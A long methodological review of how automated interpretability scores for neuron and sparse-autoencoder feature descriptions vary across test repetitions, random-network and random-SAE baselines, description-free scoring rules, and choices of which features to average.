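Only MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT appear in both studies, so CoSy's results can't be used to check whether Linear Explanations beats the other methods. MILAN scores far below the other two in both studies. Its AUC of 0.44 on ResNet-50 in CoSy is below chance, but in the automated test with SigLIP its correlation on the same layer was 0.092, about half of CLIP-Dissect's. Its descriptions therefore seem to contain some information that was lost when Stable Diffusion generated images from them.

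CLIP-Dissect and INVERT score close to each other on ResNet-50 in both studies. CoSy puts INVERT ahead on AUC and CLIP-Dissect ahead on mean activation difference. With human raters, INVERT leads under the SigLIP prior and CLIP-Dissect leads under the 5% prior. The gaps there are too small to favor either method.

On ViT-B/16, INVERT scores highest on both of CoSy's metrics, but CLIP-Dissect scores highest with human raters, whichever prior is used. The two studies used different labels, metrics and units. Kopf and colleagues took their units from the network's second-to-last layer, while Oikarinen's team used hidden units inside layer 11. Running both tests on the same units and descriptions would show whether the choice of test changes which method scores highest.

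## How much scores change when the test is repeated

Even when researchers keep to one test, scores can change if they repeat it with other passages, another explainer or a reworded description. van der Ben and colleagues measured these changes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two language models: Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, and Apertus-8B, with 8 billion. They varied one thing at a time:

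| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub |
| Random draw | Five sets of ten passages, drawn from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original description and three rewordings |
| Architecture | Three SAE designs, called BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Standard |

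Each experiment covered roughly 160 to 270 features per model. The metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from *FADE*. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. In the two experiments that varied the corpus and the draw, the explainer wrote a new description each time, so the description changed as well as the test.

### A measure of reliability

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The example below compares four features' scores on a first run with their scores on two possible second runs.

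| Feature | First run | Second run, similar | Second run, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let *k* be the number of runs, *B* the variance of the features' average scores multiplied by *k*, and *W* the variance of a feature's own scores across runs, averaged over features. Then:

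ICC = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1) · *W*)

With the similar run, *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.01, so the ICC is 0.11/0.13 = 0.85. With the reshuffled run, *B* is 0.053 and *W* is 0.06, so the ICC is −0.06. A value near zero means one run's scores don't help predict the next run's. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) points out that the acceptable level should depend on the use.

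These are the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

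Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have kept the scores more stable. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC for simulation was still 0.80, but for purity it fell from 0.65 to 0.46. Drawing different passages almost entirely erased the original ranking on every metric except fuzzing.

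A low ICC can also mean that the features barely differ. The detection test used ten activating passages and ten random ones, with a yes-or-no answer for each, so scores move in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between features within one draw was also about 0.05, so a single changed answer could move a feature a long way up or down the ranking. Mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which leaves few real differences between features to detect. Fuzzing scores are much higher in other studies, so van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every change may not apply there.

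### Steady averages and changing lists

The ICC covers all features, but researchers often want only the best few. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided the result by its expected value for random lists, *k*/(2*N* − *k*) for lists of *k* out of *N* features. They call this ratio the *lift*. A lift of 1 is the overlap expected by chance.

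On Apertus, the mean detection score was between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, but the lift for the top ten was 0.99. The average hardly moved because some features gained about as much as others lost. The choice of draw would not have affected a comparison of average scores, but someone who wanted ten well-described features for steering the model, tracing a circuit or inspecting by hand would have got an almost entirely different ten from each draw.

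The mean score can also change while the ranking of features stays similar. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) ran simulation on 49 GPT-2 features with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of permitted answers. The mean score was 0.478 on short snippets stored by Neuronpedia and 0.331 on longer passages, but the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. A follow-up experiment linked the gap to passage length, as the same activations scored 0.084 higher in 17-token passages than in 64-token ones. A researcher could use either set of texts to choose among these features with fair confidence, but it would be a mistake to compare one paper's score on short snippets with another's on longer passages.

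### Why simulation scores moved so much between draws

Simulation scores are the one large exception to the steady averages. Their means over the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If chance affected each feature independently, a mean over about 240 features would typically vary by only about 0.02. Something must have raised or lowered nearly all the scores in a draw together, and in almost the same way for both models. One possible cause is a random seed that picked passages from the same positions in every feature's top 100, or put them in the same order.

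van der Ben and colleagues highlight a Pythia feature for algebraic equations. Its five descriptions were nearly identical, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. In four of the five draws, that is within 0.1 of the mean for all features, so most of the swing has little to do with this feature.

A shared shift also distorts the ICC. The version used for draws assumes that runs don't differ systematically, and Liljequist and colleagues call it "invalid and misleading" when they do. They recommend using a version that ignores shared shifts alongside one that counts them. I roughly calculated the version that ignores shifts from the published means and standard deviations, and got 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both values still show very poor reliability. The lifts for the top ten, which a shared shift can't affect, were also at chance (0.82 and 0.97).

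Scores may be unstable because the test is small. The simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print calls for one number per passage, not one per token. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.3 with ten numbers and about 0.2 with twenty, close to the spread the researchers found between features within a draw.

Chen's simulation scores were much steadier, partly because they used hundreds of tokens per feature and partly because Chen kept each description fixed. Chen estimates their split-half reliability, which measures how closely the rankings from two halves of the passages match, at 0.93 for the stored snippets and 0.89 for the longer passages. Ten passages were still too few to choose between descriptions of the same feature, because the best-scoring description differed between two halves of the same set 25% to 31% of the time.

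### When the description changes too

van der Ben and colleagues considered whether comparing the descriptions from different runs could serve as a cheap check on the scores. They measured similarity with a text encoder and found high averages, such as 0.89 across draws and 0.84 across corpora on Pythia, even where scores were unstable. They conclude that the check doesn't work. But this encoder gives high values to almost anything. For one Apertus feature, the four corpora produced descriptions about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, and their average similarity was 0.81. So 0.84 is no evidence that the descriptions agreed.

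Some changes between corpora are reasonable. The explainer linked one Pythia feature to bacteria and infection on web text and to "computer viruses" on code, and the feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. A specialised feature can also score badly on Wikipedia because Wikipedia rarely contains what it responds to. van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but report that reliability was also poor between Pile and C4, where specialisation is a weaker explanation.

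For methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a simpler check. Researchers randomly draw new datasets from the probing dataset, with some inputs repeated and others left out, and run the method on each. If "dog" wins in 80 of 100 datasets and "cat" in the other 20, they can report "dog" with a frequency of 80%. This measures how much the label depends on which inputs happened to be sampled. Like splitting a dataset in half, it can't show whether the label would hold on other kinds of images.

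### Is the pipeline really more important than the architecture?

van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance in scores among the five things they changed. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% to the draw and under 7% to the architecture. For detection on Apertus, they attribute 50% to the corpus and 11% to the architecture, which they describe as its peak. (Their appendix has different figures: 50% and 2% for simulation, 46% and 15% for detection.) They conclude that the pipeline outweighs the architecture for every metric on both models.

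These percentages probably aren't comparable. Researchers can compare one feature's scores across draws, but a feature of one SAE has no counterpart in another, so they can compare two architectures only by their average scores. The published figures suggest that the architecture's share reflects changes in the average, while the other shares reflect changes in individual features' scores. For simulation on Pythia, the variance of the three architecture means is 0.006, and the variance of one feature's scores across draws is about 0.12. This ratio of 1 to 20 is close to the ratio of 2% to 50% in the appendix. An average over hundreds of features varies much less than a single feature's score, so the architecture's share was bound to be small.

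A fairer comparison uses averages throughout. This table gives the standard deviation of the mean score across versions, for Pythia:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| Corpus | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| Paraphrase | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Explainer | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Architecture | 0.077 | 0.012 |

For simulation, the draw still matters far more than the architecture, but for detection the architecture matters more than the draw and about as much as the corpus. On Apertus, BatchTopK had a mean detection score of 0.700, compared with 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two designs. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although van der Ben and colleagues describe all the Apertus differences as small. The gap may come from features with too few activating passages for a full test rather than from the design. Still, the conclusion that "pipeline choices outweigh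 architecture" is sound for single features and for simulation, but not for average detection scores.

Where the architecture made little difference to the scores, the three designs may be about equally easy to describe, in which case a good test would find no difference. To show that a test misses real differences, researchers would need a pair of SAEs that they know differ in how easy they are to describe.

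The experiments also changed one thing at a time, so they can't show whether, say, changing the corpus lowers scores more for one architecture than for another. And a variance estimated from two explainers or three architectures is very rough.

Retraining could also change the scores, since each architecture was represented by one trained SAE per model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studied which features reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. Features that tend to reappear had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. Two SAEs of the same design could therefore have different average scores if one learned more of these features.

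### Changing the explainer or the scorer

Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers write descriptions that score higher, and that a smaller scorer gives lower detection and fuzzing scores. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two explainers of similar size and found similar mean scores. For detection on Pythia, the means were 0.643 and 0.637 and the ICC was 0.75, but the lift of 2.56 corresponds to only one shared feature in the top ten. Ties are a likely reason, because scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features must have had the same high score.

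The gap between two explainers can also depend on the test passages. With Jev as the scorer, Chen found that descriptions by GPT-4o mini beat those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 on the stored snippets (p = 0.044) and by 0.062 on the longer passages (p = 0.15). Only the difference on the stored snippets is statistically significant.

van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary the scorer, so their figures leave out a further source of variation. Chen compared two scorers on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812 on the same items. In Paulo and colleagues' work, by comparison, the median fuzzing scores of a larger and a smaller SAE for Gemma 2 9B were 0.76 and 0.73. Changing the scorer can thus move a score by more than the difference a paper wants to report.

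Using the same model again doesn't guarantee the same score. Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B locally on the stored items and got 0.861 instead of 0.812. With 500 features, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and Chen notes that the software running the model was different. The local version didn't reproduce the order of the two Gemma SAEs. It scored the larger one 0.025 lower than the smaller one, though the uncertainty range includes zero and the test items weren't the original ones. Even repeated requests to the same service can return slightly different scores. When Chen sent Jev the same inputs twice, fewer than 10% of the token scores matched exactly, but the correlation between the two runs was above 0.99.

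A commercial scorer can also be withdrawn. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, so nobody can repeat its half of the comparison. Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and kept the original prompt and the program for reading the answers. The program couldn't read 25% of Gemma's replies, mostly because of badly formed lists, compared with 16 of Llama's 8,102. This left only 386 of the 500 features for the comparison. A replacement scorer can therefore change which features are compared as well as their scores. Open weights avoid the shutdown problem, but the Llama result shows that researchers also need to record the software and settings.

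### What a comparison of two autoencoders can claim

Researchers who test two SAEs with the same corpus, explainer and scorer can claim that one scored higher on average under those conditions. They can't use a score from another paper as a baseline unless the conditions match, and they shouldn't name the best features after a single draw. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check, with several draws by default, before interpreting such scores.

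The number of draws needed depends on the claim. To rank features, researchers can average each feature's scores over *m* draws, which raises the reliability to *m* · ICC / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ICC). The table applies this formula to the ICCs for draws. For simulation, it uses the estimate that excludes the shared shift.

| Metric and model | ICC with one draw | Draws needed for 0.5 | Draws needed for 0.75 |
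|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.35 | 2 | 6 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.18 | 5 | 14 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.16 | 6 | 16 |
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.12 | 8 | 22 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.07 | 14 | 40 |

Using more passages in each draw should have much the same effect.

Using the same draws for both SAEs matters more when comparing averages. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.756 for the Standard design and 0.682 for BatchTopK, a gap of 0.074. If each SAE had its own draws, and the means varied as much as those above, it would take more than 80 draws per SAE for the gap to be twice its standard error. But the means for Pythia and Apertus rose and fell together, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 0.034. If two SAEs tested on shared draws behaved the same way, five draws would reduce the standard error to about 0.015, which is small enough to make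 the gap clear.

More draws don't help if the sample of features is too small. Four of the Pythia experiments include a run with the same SAE, corpus, explainer and scorer but a new random sample of features. The mean simulation scores in those runs were 0.670, 0.682, 0.705 and 0.740, a range almost as wide as the gap between the Standard and BatchTopK designs.

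## Scores earned by random networks and by rules that ignore the description

Averaging over several draws can show that one SAE scores higher than another. To interpret either score on its own, researchers also need a floor, which is the score the same procedure gives when the thing they hope to find is missing. Chance can be far too low a floor. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, a score of 0.90 is 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score. If the same pipeline scores 0.88 on a network with random weights, 0.90 is only 17% of the way from that floor to a perfect score.

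*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. Correcting for the number of regions tested removes that result. Other cases are harder to detect, according to the paper, because the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. To find those cases, researchers have to run the whole pipeline on something they know learned nothing.

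### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- *Trained:* the ordinary model.
- *Re-randomised:* random noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original.
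- *Re-randomised except the embeddings:* the same, but the model keeps its learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- *Untrained:* the weights the model had before training began.
- *Control:* the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token appears, so the same word never looks the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, measured by AUC. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control scores near chance. Detection gives similar results.

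Trained and random models with overlapping scores may still differ slightly. If the AUCs of single features had a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap below about 0.04 between two samples of 100 features would be hard to detect. The result also depends on the model. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of one-layer language models in which description scores separated trained from random models well.

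The random and trained networks had different kinds of features. In the random networks, many features responded to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One feature in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Development Authority" in passages about local economies. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over the distinct tokens in the passages that activated it most strongly. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. In the random networks, features with high entropy usually had low scores. The trained network had some features with both high entropy and high scores, which an average over all features hides.

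### Blind metrics, or real structure in random networks?

One reading of these results is that description scores don't measure learned computation. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a metric that scores its features as highly as a trained network's can't be measuring what the trained network learned.

Alternatively, random networks may preserve real structure in the text, and the descriptions of it may be correct. A random network still produces much the same pattern of activity each time it processes the same token. If a feature is active only on "papers", "the word 'papers'" is an accurate description and deserves a high score.

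This structure can survive multiplication by a random matrix. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists how active each feature is and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE could still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues tested with small random networks on artificial data. The outputs were fairly easy to break into sparse features even when the inputs were plain noise, so random networks may create some of this structure as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

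The control supports the second reading. Its weights are fully trained, but its scores fall to near chance when tokens no longer have consistent embeddings. So the scores do reflect a real property of the text, namely which words it contains. Some descriptions of a random network's features are still inaccurate. One feature was active on "Stark" in all three of its printed examples, including "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as active on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

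The two readings are compatible because a fuzzing score can be a fair grade for a description without showing whether training produced the pattern described or whether the SAE captured the network's activity well. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their standard SAE did, but its description scores were similar.

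### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an *encoder*, which decides when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. They tried three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder:* the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
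- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder:* the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

GPT-4o mini described 200 features of each SAE, then predicted which of 100 passages activated each feature. Half of the passages did. With one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the version with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. The paper's summary reports the comparison as 0.90 to 0.87.

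It also compares the SAEs on two other tests. Probing measures how well a single feature can identify a property such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without disturbing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
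| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks. Korznikov and colleagues ran 60 significance tests on probing and editing across three layers, two models and two SAE designs. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of them, even though each test had only three training runs per SAE.

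The gap in description scores may also be real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reran a similar test on one SAE with five random seeds and got a standard deviation of 0.004, from which it calculates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. The gap here is 0.02 or 0.03, although that threshold comes from a different SAE. Even if the gap is real, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence of what the SAE learned, because an SAE with nearly random directions scores almost as high.

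Descriptions cover when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and in both decoder baselines the encoder is fully trained. It learned to make random directions useful for rebuilding the activations, so its features may not be the network's own, but their activity isn't random. The soft-frozen decoder is also freer than its name suggests, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to the starting one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes only that such tied scores limit what a high score establishes about what the decoder learned.

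For description scores, the frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines, because it is the only one with random weights determining when features are active. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. So the description score distinguishes a trained encoder from a random one, though a fair number of the random encoder's features still seemed interpretable.

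Bolukbasi and colleagues compared BERT's neurons with random directions, and human annotators found patterns about equally often in both. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering 6.8 of the top ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But the study included only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, so it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in how often patterns appeared. In the image network AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that rotating the units left 80% fewer distinct concepts with a matching unit. Random directions are therefore much harder to beat on some tests than on others.

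With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check how many an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. But artificial features have no meaning in words, so nobody can score descriptions of them. For the same reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* could show that description scores are repeatable but not that they are valid.

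### Getting the answers from the test items

To find a baseline, Chen answered the test items with rules that use neither the description nor the text. Chen mainly tested fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Chen used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

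Suppose a feature's activations in one passage are 10, 4 and 1 on three tokens and 0 on the rest. The software marks tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, so it marks two. In the non-activating passages it marks *n* random tokens, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. If all the activating passages are like this one, *n* is 3, and anyone could get every item right by counting the marks, without reading the description or the passages.

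In the real runs, non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating passages averaged 1.9. Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly *n* marks and "yes" otherwise. Its only mistakes were on the roughly 6% of activating passages that had exactly *n* marks.

| Stored fuzzing runs | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Balanced accuracy of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 GPT-2 features | Count marks, given *n* | 0.969 | 0.838 |
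| 500 GPT-2 features | Count marks, without *n* | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| 500 other GPT-2 features | Count marks, without *n* | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Count marks, given *n* | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Count marks, without *n* | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Supplying *n* helps the rule considerably, since a scorer would have to work it out. The version without *n* answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. Chen devised this version after seeing the first results, then fixed it before testing it on 500 other features, where the result replicated. On the Gemma features, the interval for its lead runs from −0.13 to 0.17, so it may have no lead there.

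Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not their marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. Running a published version of the scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs reproduced those marks and the order in which each run's items were stored. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version it used.

A newer version of EleutherAI's software reveals the answer through a different cue. It marks the 25th token in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones. A rule that checks only this position has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Heap and colleagues used software from the same project. Their scorer probably wasn't relying on cues of this kind, because their control scored near chance and such cues would have raised its score too.

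A rule that ignores the description can also score well in simulation. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak on the ninth, or middle, token. If a feature were active only on the middle token, equally strongly in 20 of 25 snippets and not at all in the other five, predicting 1 for every middle token and 0 elsewhere would give a correlation of 0.89. On real features the same rule averages 0.732, lower than 0.89 because neighbouring tokens are often active too and activations vary in strength. On the 49 features that Chen scored with the commercial model Jev, the rule averaged 0.720, well above Jev's 0.478 with the real descriptions.

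OpenAI's published tests for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five top passages before the random ones. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. This rule's correlation averaged 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. The comparison shows how much correlation comes, on real neurons, just from telling top passages from random ones. GPT-4 did predict some of the differences between tokens in the same passage, since its correlation within passages averaged 0.143.

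### Did the scorers use the shortcuts?

The language models may not have used the number of marks, even though a rule that only counts them scores 0.969, because the models also had the description and the text. To test this, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length and ran the fuzzing test again. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001.

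The best score from a rule that ignores the description therefore fell by almost half, while Llama's stayed at 0.86. Llama scored below the best rule on the original items and far above it on the new ones. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every such rule on the same items. That is a sensible condition for trusting a published score, but a scorer that read the description may still fail it.

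The results for other scorers are less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it may have used position as a cue. Llama's acceptance rate on such passages was only 4 points lower, within the range of chance, so Gemini's drop probably wasn't just because the passages were harder. Chen couldn't rescore the Gemini model because it had been discontinued. Its replacement, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher with the new marks, though a scorer that relied on the old ones would be expected to score lower. Neither of the original scorers seemed to use the count.

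The centred snippets didn't inflate Jev's scores either. Chen cut the same passages both with the strongest token in the middle and with it at a random position, and centring lowered the score by 0.006.

Chen also tested whether the centring cue changes the ranking of features. If the cue seriously distorted the ranking, Jev's ranking on the stored snippets should correlate more with the middle-token rule's ranking than with Jev's own ranking on clean text. The correlation was 0.51 with the rule's ranking and 0.73 with the clean-text ranking. This is only weak evidence that the rankings are safe, because the test may be unable to detect harm. When Chen planted a position cue in real data, the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials, probably because the planted cue raised the scores but hardly changed their order.

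The strongest evidence that a scorer can use descriptions comes from the clean text. Chen cut 64-token passages for each of 49 features. About half contained an activation at a random position, and the rest were cut at random from other text. The middle-token rule now scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, and the real description scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from predicting differences between tokens within a passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

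Shortcuts are a bigger risk for scorers trained on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in the stored snippets, and it scored 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without descriptions scored 0.438, 83% as much. On clean text, the first model's score fell to 0.193. A group that trains its own simulator on centred snippets could easily mistake learned shortcuts for use of the descriptions.

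### What each baseline can rule out

Each of these baselines removes something different, so beating one says little about the others.

| Baseline | What it removes | What a clear lead over it rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled description | The link between description and feature | Any description would have scored as well | Whether training produced the pattern |
| Description-free rule | The description and the text | The way the items were built could explain the score | Whether the description is too broad |
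| Random features | Learned features, but not the trained network | Arbitrary features of the same network would score as well | Whether the pattern comes from the text alone |
| Random network | Everything the network learned | The text and the network's design are enough for the score | Whether the network uses the feature |

The correct description of the "papers" feature in a random network should easily outscore a shuffled one, so a researcher could fairly say that the description fits. But the score would not be evidence that the network learned anything about papers.

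If a trained network's features score no higher than a random network's, the result shows only that this score doesn't distinguish them. The trained features may still be more interesting, as the entropy results suggest.

The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks resembled trained ones more closely than untrained networks did on several measures of how well SAEs reconstruct activations. They think this is because re-randomising keeps the weights at their trained size. A paper that used only the untrained network as a baseline could therefore make its trained SAE look better. Random features also vary. For a description score, they should at least have random activity, which a frozen decoder doesn't provide.

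These baselines also differ greatly in how much compute they need. A counting rule needs almost none, and shuffled descriptions require one more run of the scorer. A random network requires training a new SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the smallest possible p-value with *B* random versions is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Training 20 SAEs at that speed would take ten days on one GPU.

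A study that compares two ways of describing the same features can probably skip the random network, because its claim is about the descriptions and not about what the network learned. It still needs the shuffled descriptions and the counting rule. The random network matters most for a study that presents high scores as evidence that an SAE found concepts the network learned. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that, for large models, the usual average score may not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

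## Which units are reported and how they are averaged

Baselines and repeated tests only help with units that have a score. Many units never get one, and the units left out of the headline score are rarely a random sample of the layer.

Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 features. In the collected text, 200 are never active and another 250 are active on fewer than ten passages, too few for a test. The explainer returns nothing usable for 50 more. The remaining 500 get a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is chance level. The researcher excludes the lowest 100, which average 0.30, and reports a mean of 0.70 for the other 400.

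| Features in the mean | Number | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Those above the quality cut | 400 | 0.70 |
| All that have a score | 500 | 0.62 |
| Also failed descriptions, scored as 0 | 550 | 0.56 |
| Also rarely active features, scored as 0 | 800 | 0.39 |
| Also inactive features, scored as 0 | 1,000 | 0.31 |

Scoring all 600 excluded features as zero, including the 100 below the cut, would give a mean of 0.28.

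Zero is a fair score for a failed description, because the method was tried and produced nothing, but it is a poor guess for a rarely active feature, which nobody has tested. The 450 inactive and rarely active features could score anything from 0 to 1, so the mean over all 1,000 features could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.76. The right score for a failure also depends on the metric. On balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5, a mean of 0.70 over 400 features would become 0.58 over 1,000 if the other 600 scored at chance.

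### Features with too few examples

The number of features that drop out depends heavily on the model. Van der Ben and colleagues randomly sampled features from one SAE for each of their two models and checked whether the features activated in four collections of text, each with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens.

| | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features sampled | 300 | 2,000 |
| Active in at least one collection | 258 | 264 |
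| Active in all four | 190 | 189 |
| Ten activating examples in at least one collection | 143 | 130 |
| Ten activating examples in all four | 121 | 128 |

On Apertus, requiring ten activating examples removes 51% of the active features, leaving 130, or 6.5% of those sampled. Van der Ben and colleagues required only one example in their own experiments, so some of their descriptions rest on fewer than ten. They set the activation threshold at 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus because activations in the two models have very different scales.

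The choice of text also affects which features are averaged. The number of Pythia features with at least one example ranged from 258 on the Pile to 215 on Wikipedia. Every feature that was active anywhere was active on the Pile, so switching to Wikipedia would remove 43 features and add none. If those 43 averaged 0.30 and the other 215 averaged 0.60, the mean would be 0.55 on the Pile and 0.60 on Wikipedia, even if no feature's score changed. When van der Ben and colleagues compared collections, they avoided this by using only features active in all four.

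Zhang and Wang required features to be active much more often. They needed 80 activating passages for each feature and typically searched 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, so a feature had to be active in at least 5% of passages. One of their SAEs has 65,536 features, of which 40 are active on a typical token, so the average feature is active on 0.06% of tokens and in at most about 1% of passages. Their example of a feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles would be active on two or three tokens in the whole search, and they would have excluded it. Their results describe the more frequent features, which suits their question but doesn't support a claim about whole SAEs.

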